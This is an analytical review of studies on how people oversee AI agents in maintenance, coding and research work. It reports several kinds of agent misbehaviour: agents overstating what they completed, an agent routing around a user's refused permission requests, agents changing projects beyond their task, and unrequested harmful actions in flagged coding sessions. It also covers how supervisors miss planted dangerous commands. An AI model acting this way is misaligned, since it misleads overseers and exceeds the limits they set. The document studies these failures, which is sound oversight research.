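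A service can also alert someone other than a clinician. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that notifies a friend or relative the user has chosen. Trained reviewers check each case first and aim to do so within an hour. The service doesn't have to phone users, but the friend or relative has to judge how serious the danger is.

Glasner and colleagues propose putting the structured risk questions in the app, so that counsellors immediately phone only people with an acute result. Others would get help with safety planning, and their therapist could be involved if they have one. This could greatly reduce calls, but the approach depends on people answering honestly on screen. This screening might have missed the person with the acute result, whose first alert came from the ordinary questionnaire a month before they disclosed a plan.

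## Maintenance agents and the feedback of engineers

Maintenance agents diagnose faults in machines, such as air-conditioning chillers, or in running software, such as a shop's search engine, and suggest what to do about them. Engineers can check a diagnosis before anyone acts on it, or correct the agent afterwards so that it handles the next fault better. Maintenance should be a good field for measuring both kinds of oversight, because someone often opens the machine or reverses the software change and finds out whether the diagnosis was right. So far, though, researchers have mostly measured the agents' performance rather than what the engineers add.

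### A benchmark with nobody to ask

For *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with reliability engineers to write 141 tasks about four chillers and two air handling units, which condition and circulate air, in a data centre. The agents can search 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how such equipment fails, and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. In one task, the agent is asked how much energy a chiller will use in a given week. The readings for the week before are all zero because the chiller was off, so the agent should answer that it can't make a forecast.

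Patel and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, a supervising agent calls on one specialist agent at a time and reads each result before deciding what to do next. In the second, the system plans all the steps before carrying them out. GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks with the first design, the best result of seven models. With the second, it completed only 38%, and the best model completed 46%. GPT-4.1's 27-point drop is about twice the 12.8 points it gained from a simulated user in tests by Wu and colleagues. The tasks are different, but the comparison shows how much an estimate of human uplift could depend on the agent's design.

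AssetOpsBench includes no human intervention, so nobody answers an agent's questions or corrects its work. People did write the tasks, rate how realistic a sample of them was, and check the language model that scored the runs.

Agents failed to ask for clarification in about 10% of the runs that Patel and colleagues analysed, so the researchers let the specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions. With Llama 4 Maverick, task completion rose from 59% to 66%, or about ten more tasks. This is not evidence about human help, because the answers came from the supervising agent, whose only information about the equipment was what people had already put into the request or the records. Llama 4 Maverick also scored the runs in which it was the agent.

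Later results show how much the baseline can rise without human help. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, used an earlier release of the benchmark with 139 tasks. They reorganised the benchmark's records into a knowledge graph, a database that stores machines, sensors, events and the links between them. GPT-4 then wrote database queries instead of reading documents, and its score rose from 65% to between 82% and 83%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored about the same.

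The same authors also reached 99% with a program that used no language model, but they wrote it for the benchmark's own types of question and scored it differently from the original study. The program answered 53 of the 139 tasks from built-in knowledge, without searching the graph. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do on unfamiliar equipment.

Many of the original failures were invented equipment numbers and miscounted events, according to Mandarapu and Kunkunuru. An engineer who caught such errors would have improved the agent's results, but a better database also improved them. A fair test of what engineers add should therefore start with an agent that already has well-organised data. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may need even less help.

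### Whether engineers know the answer

Engineers can correct a wrong diagnosis only if they recognise that it's wrong, and the agent's report may not help them do so. In an automated analysis of 881 runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. An engineer who read only the final report could easily accept the overstated claim.

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured what practitioners know when they work without an agent. Software generated the benchmark's 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that experts wrote for monitoring equipment. Each question describes the sensor conditions that set off an alert, and the person or model has to choose the most likely cause or the right thing to inspect. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions without looking anything up. With four options per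 question, guessing would score 25%.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All nine practitioners | All 40 | 45.0% |
| Four practitioners with relevant experience | 20 on air handling units | 43.8% |
| The same four | 3 on chillers | 41.7% |
| Best practitioner | All 40 | 67.5% |
| Average of 29 language models | All 40 | 56.0% |
| Best language model | All 40 | 80.0% |

De Silva and colleagues conclude that working with the equipment doesn't give people the specialist knowledge the questions require, but the evidence for this is weak. The chiller figure is five correct answers out of 12. All four experienced practitioners listed chillers, but only one named air handling units, and another mentioned heating and ventilation in general. The best practitioner claimed only basic familiarity with the field and named no equipment.

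On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners on the panel answered correctly, although the people who wrote the rules had rated all 12 as entry-level. Random guessing would have produced only about three such questions. The practitioners must therefore have shared some wrong ideas, or the answer key must have left out some reasonable answers.

The way the questions were made gives some reason to doubt the answer key. The software took each correct answer from the rule that had fired and the wrong options from unrelated rules. Experts reviewed the wording and layout, but that doesn't establish that every option marked wrong was wrong. One published example offers both "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt", and a technician who picked the one marked wrong would still inspect the belt.

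The practitioners also answered the questions themselves, whereas an engineer who oversees an agent decides whether to accept its proposed answer. Judging a proposal may be easier, especially for someone who can inspect the machine. It may also be harder, because a plausible explanation can persuade people to accept a mistake, as happened in some of the experiments with programmers.

Five experts read a model's explanations for 27 of the questions. In 85% of the paired ratings, both experts judged the explanation favourably. The experts rated the quality of the reasoning, so these ratings don't show how often they would have rejected a wrong diagnosis.

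These scores are still a reason not to let every practitioner overrule the agent at will. If the average practitioner replaced the best model's answer whenever they disagreed, accuracy on these 40 questions would fall from 80% to 45%.

Even so, practitioners may be able to catch some of the model's errors. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in some questions, changing "above 80 degrees" to "below 80 degrees", for example, so that the original answer no longer followed. They also added "None of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on the ordinary questions, still chose the original answer 63% of the time. No model of the eight tested chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time.

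An engineer who understands the machine might notice at once that a reading indicates the opposite. This is a guess, because De Silva and colleagues gave the practitioners only ordinary questions. To test it, researchers could show engineers an agent's diagnoses of faults with known causes, include some errors of this kind, and count how many right and wrong diagnoses the engineers reject.

### Advice that triggers no action

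One way to keep people in charge is to let the agent recommend repairs but never order them. O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*. The Condition Insight Agent runs inside commercial maintenance software, and they evaluated it on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites.

In the workflow that O'Donncha and colleagues describe, a practitioner selects a machine, and ordinary software gathers its work orders, meter readings, alerts and known failure modes into a structured summary. A language model reads this summary, labels the machine "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", explains the label and recommends what to do. A separate program labels the machine by applying fixed rules to the same evidence, and the system compares the two labels. The practitioner then uses the result to decide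 what to inspect or repair first.

Most of the measurements concern the language model. When it read raw records, 21.4% of its statements had no support in the evidence, compared with 0.3% when it read the structured summary. Another language model judged whether the statements had support. Detailed instructions raised the first model's agreement with the rule-based labels from 70% to 91%. The rules can be wrong about the machine, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee that the model is right.

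O'Donncha and colleagues report that practitioners sometimes overrode the agent, mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes to operations. They don't say how many overrides there were or how many turned out to be right, and they didn't compare the agent's recommendations with the practitioners' final decisions, so they didn't isolate the effect of human intervention. The practitioners' reasons suggest that many overrides supplied a missing fact rather than corrected faulty reasoning. For example, the agent could take into account a pump replacement planned for next week once someone had entered it in the records.

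The claimed time saving also leaves out the time people would spend checking the agent's summaries. Practitioners estimated that gathering and comparing the evidence for one machine takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the agent produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. For 1,500 machines, the manual work would take 500 to 750 hours. If a practitioner spent five minutes checking each summary, the checking would take 125 hours. That would still be a large saving, but nobody has measured how long checking takes.

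The records needed for a better test may already exist. For each override, an operator could record what the agent recommended, what the practitioner did and what the repair crew found. This would show how often overrides correct the agent and how often they reject good advice. To find the agent's errors that practitioners missed, the operator would also have to inspect a random sample of machines where practitioners followed the agent.

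### Human review as an untested recommendation

Researchers often recommend human review because an AI system makes too many mistakes to work alone. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models sort more than 400 wind turbine maintenance records by the type of work and the problem. They found no model reliable enough to do this alone, and recommended that a model suggest labels for a technician or other expert to confirm, which they believed would keep accuracy "near-perfect".

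They did not test this arrangement. No experts reviewed the models' suggestions, and the main comparison used GPT-5's labels as the standard instead of expert-verified labels. A model could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with GPT-5 when GPT-5 was wrong.

An earlier study that Malyi and colleagues cite also makes near-perfect accuracy unlikely. Two expert organisations independently labelled the same wind turbine records, and the failure rates calculated from their labels differed by more than 300% for some parts of the turbine. If experts disagree that much, having one of them decide the final label can't guarantee that it's correct. It could make the labels more consistent if the expert mostly accepts the model's suggestions, but the expert would then also accept many of its errors.

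A model's confidence ratings might help an operator choose which labels to review. In the study, the labels that OpenAI's o3 marked as high-confidence matched GPT-5's much better than those it marked as low-confidence, with scores of 0.91 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored only 0.64 on its high-confidence labels. The operator could send o3's low-confidence labels to an expert, but the same approach would miss many of Phi-4's disagreements with GPT-5. To check whether the experts improve the labels, the operator would need a set of records that several experts had discussed until they agreed.

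### How agents treat outside advice

An agent can ignore an engineer's correct answer, so the feedback may not improve the result. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured how well language models use advice that is often right but sometimes wrong. The main test used 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, divided equally among normal operation and five faults. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run from a numerical summary of the plant's readings.

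Each model diagnosed a run three times. The first time, it worked alone. The second time, it got the same information, which showed how often its answer changed by chance. The third time, it also saw the diagnosis of a specialist tool, a statistical classifier trained on other runs of the plant.

| Method | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the tool's diagnosis | 77.4% |
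| Tool alone | 83.3% |
| Best possible choice between model and tool | 92.8% |

The advice helped the models considerably, but the plant's operators would have done better following the tool and ignoring the models. Measured the same way as human help, the advice corrected 158 of the 371 diagnoses that the models had got wrong alone (43%) and made 24 of the 679 correct ones wrong (3.5%).

Most of the lost accuracy came from good advice that the models rejected. In 295 cases, the tool was right and the model, working alone, was wrong. The model stuck with a wrong answer in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the model had been right and the tool was wrong, the model ended up with a wrong answer in only 15. Safeguards that only stop an agent from following bad advice would therefore have addressed the smaller source of error.

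The models also differed greatly in how they responded to the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the corrections when it was wrong and the tool was right, but kept only 25% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the corrections and kept all of its correct answers. An engineer's advice could have almost no effect on one agent and too much on another.

Kim tried two changes to the instructions: telling the models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either, and adding a reminder of each model's first diagnosis.

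| Instructions | Final accuracy | Good advice missed | Right answers lost to bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Told to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Also reminded of its first diagnosis | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

Both changes made the models less likely to change their answers. They gave up fewer right answers but also followed less good advice, and the reminder clearly lowered accuracy. More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In a test with four of the models, a higher reasoning setting raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but accuracy with advice by only 2.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

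The adviser was software, so the study only hints at how agents would treat an engineer's advice. The tool supplied only a label, which the instructions described as background information rather than physical evidence. A model might give more weight to an engineer who reports that the belt has snapped and sends a photograph. Models may also treat a person differently from a tool, for instance by deferring to a user who is wrong. But agents can neglect human-style feedback too, as GPT-4.1 did with most of the simulated user's feedback on coding tasks in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

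An agent can ignore an engineer's feedback, but it can't ignore an engineer who takes control and replaces its diagnosis. Replacing the diagnosis is safer than giving feedback when the engineer is known to be more accurate than the agent. When neither is clearly better, the operator needs to know which of them to trust on which faults. In Kim's test, choosing correctly between the model and the tool every time would have raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points over using the tool alone.

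### Thirteen days with and without feedback

Engineers can also try to improve an agent's future diagnoses. *Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks after the shopping search engine of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. About 100 engineers maintain the search engine's software, which changes dozens of times a day. The agent checks new releases, inspects the system for hidden problems and diagnoses the cause of alerts.

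For each part of the system, the agent has a "skill", a document that specifies which data to fetch, which background knowledge to consult and how to reason about them. An engineer who finds a mistake describes it in an ordinary message. Software then works out whether the agent fetched the wrong data or reasoned badly from the right data, and rewrites the corresponding part of the skill. It also stores the case so that the agent can recall it in similar cases.

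Liu and colleagues tested the agent with and without this feedback path for 13 days on live alerts. Both versions started at about 75% to 80% accuracy. With the path, accuracy stayed above 80% apart from a brief dip around the seventh day, when a burst of new kinds of failure occurred. Without it, accuracy fell almost steadily to about 32%.

The test didn't show how much of this apparently very large benefit came from engineers' feedback, because switching off the path froze all of the agent's skills and knowledge, including the parts it normally updates without help. A language model writes a new skill whenever the agent meets an unfamiliar part of the system, and it extracts lessons from every new case whether or not an engineer has commented. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the updates during the 13 days came from engineers, so their feedback could account for most of the benefit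 or very little of it.

Two other tests in the study hint that automatic updates mattered. On 104 past events, the agent got 82 right on the first attempt with skills written by a language model, 74 without any stored knowledge, and 67 with fixed skills written by people. These differences are all much smaller than the fall to 32%. The frozen agent probably fell that far because it kept encountering new problems for which it had no skill. If it remained 75% accurate on familiar problems and failed on every new one, new problems would have made up 57% of the alerts on the last day. The software could have written skills for many of those by itself.

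The accuracy figures may also depend on how well engineers check the diagnoses. For the agent's overall results in production, Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if a practitioner confirmed it. If a practitioner confirmed a convincing but wrong diagnosis, it could raise the measured accuracy and enter the agent's memory as a lesson. Later checking a random sample of diagnoses against the actual repairs would show how often this happens.

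### Engineers' corrections on six failed cases

A smaller test by Liu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the engineers' contribution. The software had up to five attempts at writing a suitable skill for each of the 104 past events, and it failed on six. Senior engineers then explained in ordinary language what had gone wrong, and the software revised the skill. After up to three rounds of corrections, five of the six succeeded.

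The published counts show how this compares with simply letting the software try again.

| Step | Cases still failing | Fixed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Second automatic attempt | 22 | 6 |
| Third automatic attempt | 16 | 6 |
| Fourth automatic attempt | 10 | 3 |
| Fifth automatic attempt | 7 | 1 |
| First correction by engineers | 6 | 3 |
| Second correction | 3 | 1 |
| Third correction | 2 | 1 |

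Each automatic retry fixed some of the remaining cases. The fifth attempt fixed one in seven, and at that rate three more retries would have fixed about two of the last six. Five were fixed with the engineers' corrections, so the corrections probably helped, but a difference of three cases is weak evidence.

The engineers' corrections may also have given the agent the answers. Senior engineers wrote both the correct diagnosis for each of the 104 events and the corrections. A correction that names the cause will help the agent pass that case, but it may not help it with the next fault. A later event that the engineers hadn't seen when they wrote the correction is a better test of a revised skill.

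### Separating human feedback from automatic learning

The company could run three copies of the agent on the same alerts. The first would stay frozen, the second would write skills and learn from cases automatically, and the third would do the same but also receive the engineers' corrections. The difference between the first two would show what the agent learns by itself, and the difference between the second and third would show the effect of the engineers' feedback. The people who score the diagnoses shouldn't know which copy produced them.

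When three copies of an agent diagnose the same fault in a live service, engineers who see a good diagnosis from one copy could pass what they learn to another. To prevent this, the engineers could see the output of only one copy while the other two work in the background. The scoring team would then judge all three against the cause eventually found.

The comparison should also count the diagnoses that a correction makes worse. An engineer who tells the agent to ignore a faulty sensor at one site, for example, can fix that diagnosis but spoil others at sites where the same sensor is reliable. Running the corrected agent on cases it had solved before would reveal such losses. Without this check, the company would see the fixed case and might never connect the correction with a later failure.

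The test should run long enough to show whether corrections stay useful. In a system that changes dozens of times a day, a correction may be out of date within weeks, and engineers would have to keep repeating the work. The company could therefore compare the time engineers spend giving feedback each month with the number of extra correct diagnoses the feedback produces.

### Updates that the owners of a service approve

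Meta uses a more cautious process for changing an agent's knowledge. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the company's computing infrastructure, mainly in the systems that rank and recommend content. The agent gathers evidence and suggests causes, but people decide how to fix the problem.

After an incident, the system compares the agent's investigation with the cause that responders later established. It uses recurring gaps and feedback from on-call engineers to draft a change to the agent's instructions, tools or background knowledge. The system then replays past incidents with the change, which takes effect only after it passes quality checks and the team that owns the relevant service approves it.

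Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which servers reject requests and their programs keep stopping. An upstream service, a software change, unusual traffic or incompatible requests can all cause this. Experts wrote down how to test for each possibility and added missing checks after each incident. After several rounds, the agent could trace later incidents of this kind to an upstream source within minutes. The experts' work remained useful when the cause changed because they had taught the agent how to investigate.

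In the investigations that Meta scored, Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% and gave a useful direction in 60%. It usually produced its first useful suggestion within about seven minutes. If the 60% includes the exact causes, Diviner gave responders little help in the other 40%, and they still had to recognise which investigations those were.

Incidents in which responders used Diviner took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, but people spent only about 15% less effort on them before mitigation. Much of the human work therefore seems to have remained even when the incident ended sooner. These comparisons are observational, and typical mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold between causes, so a different mix of incidents could account for part of the gap.

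These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of human approval, because assisted incidents had the agent, the knowledge experts wrote for it and the approved updates together. The owners may stop many harmful changes, or they may approve nearly everything that has passed the replay. Meta could find out by keeping the updates that owners reject and testing them on later incidents in the background. If those updates would have made diagnoses worse, the owners are catching harmful changes that the automatic checks miss.

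Replaying past incidents also has limits. Ghosh and colleagues note that reports written after an incident often mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later, and that some of the original data may have expired. If an update contains a clue that emerged only after the repair, the agent may do very well in the replay but no better in the next incident. The service's owner may be the only person who can spot this, if they know when each piece of evidence became available.

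## What people do when they supervise agents at work

Interviews, surveys and product logs show how people outside the laboratory divide their attention between an agent's plans, actions and results.

### Four kinds of oversight work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

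One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another kept a file of standing instructions for the agent and called it the team's most important asset. But many felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because they relied on prompts and seldom wrote standing instructions. One used an agent that another team had configured, and could only guess who had chosen the model.

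One developer made a habit of planning with the agent after it made an important technical decision on its own, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project. Developers now often agree on a plan with the agent first, and one writes the crucial piece of code when the agent repeatedly misunderstands what is needed. It can be hard to know how much detail to give. If the plan describes a trip from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent may write code for exactly that trip, when the developer wanted the length of the stop to be adjustable.

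Few of the developers monitored agents live, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting it then often failed. Another developer said that redirecting an agent didn't fix the problem, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

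Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's code afterward. One developer reads and approves every line because colleagues expect them to know exactly how the code works. Reading is slow when someone else wrote the code, and one developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also adds more to read, since the agent may have changed other parts of the code while fixing the problem.

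Developers took shortcuts to save time. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. That is fair, because checking everything would cancel much of the time saved. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed silent defects after trusting passing tests. Interviews can't show how often this happens at work.

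### Attention, confidence and deadlines

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one way of overseeing an agent.

| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
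| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The top figure seems to conflict with the earlier interviews, in which developers rarely monitored agents live. Agents may have been doing longer tasks by 2026, which would give people more reason to watch. Or the two results may describe much the same behaviour, because someone can interrupt an agent "when necessary" without watching it closely.

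About 70% of respondents said they gave more attention to important or risky work, and 31.8% said they gave an agent less attention once it had proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permission requests at first, then "stopped caring" because they were all similar. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and that they would generate the code, test it and release it.

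Checking a reliable agent less can be a sensible use of time, particularly if its remaining errors are easy to fix. A deadline doesn't justify checking less in the same way, because it doesn't make the agent's errors rarer. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a considered preference. Developers should therefore be cautious about using past approvals to decide future permissions.

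People also object to some actions that permission requests don't cover. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The agent overreached even though it had permission for every step. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set.

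Nearly half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. These figures are self-reported, and people probably overestimate how careful they are. The respondents were also volunteers, many of whom may have had strong opinions about permissions.

### What a supervisor needs

Even someone who pays attention may be unable to supervise an agent well. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The person must know what the agent can and can't do, observe enough of its work, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell that the agent has gone wrong.

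Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

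Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. The lead researcher checked the data by plotting the left and right legs, which alternate when a fly walks. This check takes knowledge of flies as well as access to the data. It quickly exposes badly wrong data but might not reveal a shift of one frame.

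Deciding how much of the method to specify was also a problem. If the scientists specified every step, they did much of the thinking they wanted to test. If they gave only the goal and the data, the agent had to choose the method itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. The detailed instructions cost more to run. In everyday use, a scientist who has to spell out the whole method also loses much of the benefit of delegating.

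Observing agents also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading that much takes about half an hour, and someone who has to do so before deciding whether to intervene will usually be too late.

These cases are good evidence that a correct-looking result can hide a bad method. They are weaker evidence about timely intervention, because the scientists examined the agents' work after each run instead of watching continuously. Passi also worked on the interviews with developers, so the agreement between the two studies isn't fully independent. Nobody has yet tested whether people who meet all four conditions catch more errors than people who lack one of them.

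### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Product logs avoid the problem of self-reporting. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But inattention probably also contributes, since paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

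The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may find it easier to judge an overall approach than a single command, which would support asking for approval at that level. But a rejection may only be a request for revision, and a plan contains more to disagree with, so the two rates don't show that people check plans more accurately.

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code skip manual approval more often than new users but also interrupt more often, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

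Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. The explanation is plausible, but part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people learning how to change the default setting. If people who distrust the agent tend to stop using it early, the remaining users would also look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

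In Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users interrupted Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude stopped to check with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Oversight of difficult work therefore depends heavily on the agent recognising when it needs help, which the agents in *HiL-Bench* often failed to do.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out requests that people have turned off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or turned off approval requests for shell commands, which can change or delete files.

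In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action, blocks risky ones and sometimes leaves the decision to the user. People will therefore approve fewer actions, whatever they think of the agent, so researchers can't treat figures from before and after the change as one trend.

### Predicting when people step in

An agent that could predict when its user was about to intervene could pause at that moment and otherwise keep working. To train a model to make this prediction, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected the CowCorpus dataset, described in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. It contains 400 sessions in which 20 people worked with an agent on real websites, each doing ten set tasks and ten of their own choice. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back.

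Some people intervened to correct a mistake or break the agent out of a loop. Some added a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste, once they saw what the agent was choosing. Others took over because the agent struggled with a menu or a captcha (a test meant to keep out software). The number of interventions therefore doesn't measure how many wrong decisions people caught.

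Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four styles:

- Hands-off users rarely or never intervened.
- Takeover users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- Collaborative users made brief corrections, often earlier in the task, and handed control back.

The researchers sorted only 20 people into a number of groups chosen in advance, so other studies may find different styles. It's also unclear how much of the work people did. Their share of all actions is 35% when calculated from the published totals, but about 16% when calculated from the averages per session.

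Guo and colleagues asked models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. Users stepped in at about 37 of the 251 test steps. The last column of the table shows the F1 score, which is high only if a model predicts most interventions and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Predictor | Steps judged correctly | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
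| Never expects an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always expects one | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Best model trained on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 0.302 |

The best trained model judged no more steps correctly than a rule that always predicts no intervention. The model's scores imply that it predicted 16 interventions, eight of them correctly, and missed 29 others that happened. The improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% that Guo and colleagues report is in percentage points, relative to untrained versions of the same models, which judged fewer than a quarter of the steps correctly. The closed models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

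Even a model that predicts interventions more accurately still learns when people intervene, which may not be when they should. If a user overlooks a wrong flight, that step counts in the data as one where the agent was right to continue. An agent trained on such data could learn not to flag the errors its users tend to miss.

Guo and colleagues also built an agent that asks for input only when a model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four people had used both versions, and the questionnaire covered things like effort and control. The result suggests that people liked the new agent, but doesn't show that they caught more of its mistakes.

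### How often people correct agents

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often people complain about an agent's work, based on a much larger collection of about 16,000 real sessions. Half came from public datasets and half from an assistant used internally. About three-quarters of the sessions contained more than one user message. In 38.7% of these longer sessions, the user signalled at least one error, compared with 2.0% of sessions with a single message. More than a third of the corrections came after the agent had used a tool. By far the most common complaint was that the agent had lost track of the context.

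Lv and colleagues found these corrections with a list of words, so the 38.7% is only approximate. The 2.0% for sessions with one message suggests that some matches are false, because the user writes that message before the agent has done anything. Most of those "corrections" must refer to earlier work or match the list by accident.

Even a low rate of false matches adds up over a long session. If every message had a 2% chance of matching by accident, a session with ten messages, the median for the longer sessions, would have an 18% chance of at least one match. With 26 messages, the average, the chance would be 41%. The large gap between short and long sessions could therefore come partly from their length. This doesn't mean that most of the corrections are false, because first messages may match more often than short replies do.

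The word list can also miss errors, because users may fix the agent's code without saying so, give up or never notice the mistake. The share of sessions with a correction could therefore be higher or lower than the share in which the agent made a mistake.

### What a falling intervention rate can mean

If a company's employees intervene half as often as they did six months ago, the agent may have improved, the employees may have learned when they can trust it, or they may have stopped paying attention. The invented figures below show how each of these could produce the same fall, from 60 interventions per 1,000 tasks to 30.

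| | Agent's mistakes | Mistakes caught | Needless interventions | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Now, with a better agent | 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Now, with justified trust | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Now, with less attention | 50 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

The company can't tell these cases apart by counting interventions. It has to find out how many mistakes employees missed, for example by checking a random sample of the work they accepted.

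Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% of requests to 3%. This may be because Claude proposed fewer bad commands or because users read fewer of the requests. The two figures may also come from different groups of users.

Anthropic published data on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These figures are more informative than an approval rate because they measure what happened after people approved.

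But these shares cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 automated sessions per 10,000 of each, which would reverse the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred manual approval. Anthropic therefore can't attribute the whole difference to the type of review.

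In its research on coding sessions, Anthropic counts a session as a success if there is evidence such as passing tests or saved work, and finds that people who know the subject well succeed more often. Researchers could compare these results with how often the same people intervened, but they would also need to check later for defects that went unnoticed during the session.

A missed mistake is a sign of inattention only if the person could have noticed it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the model found that evidence contradicting the error had appeared before the run failed. Researchers could read supervised runs the same way, then check whether the evidence had appeared on the user's screen and whether the user had time to act on it.
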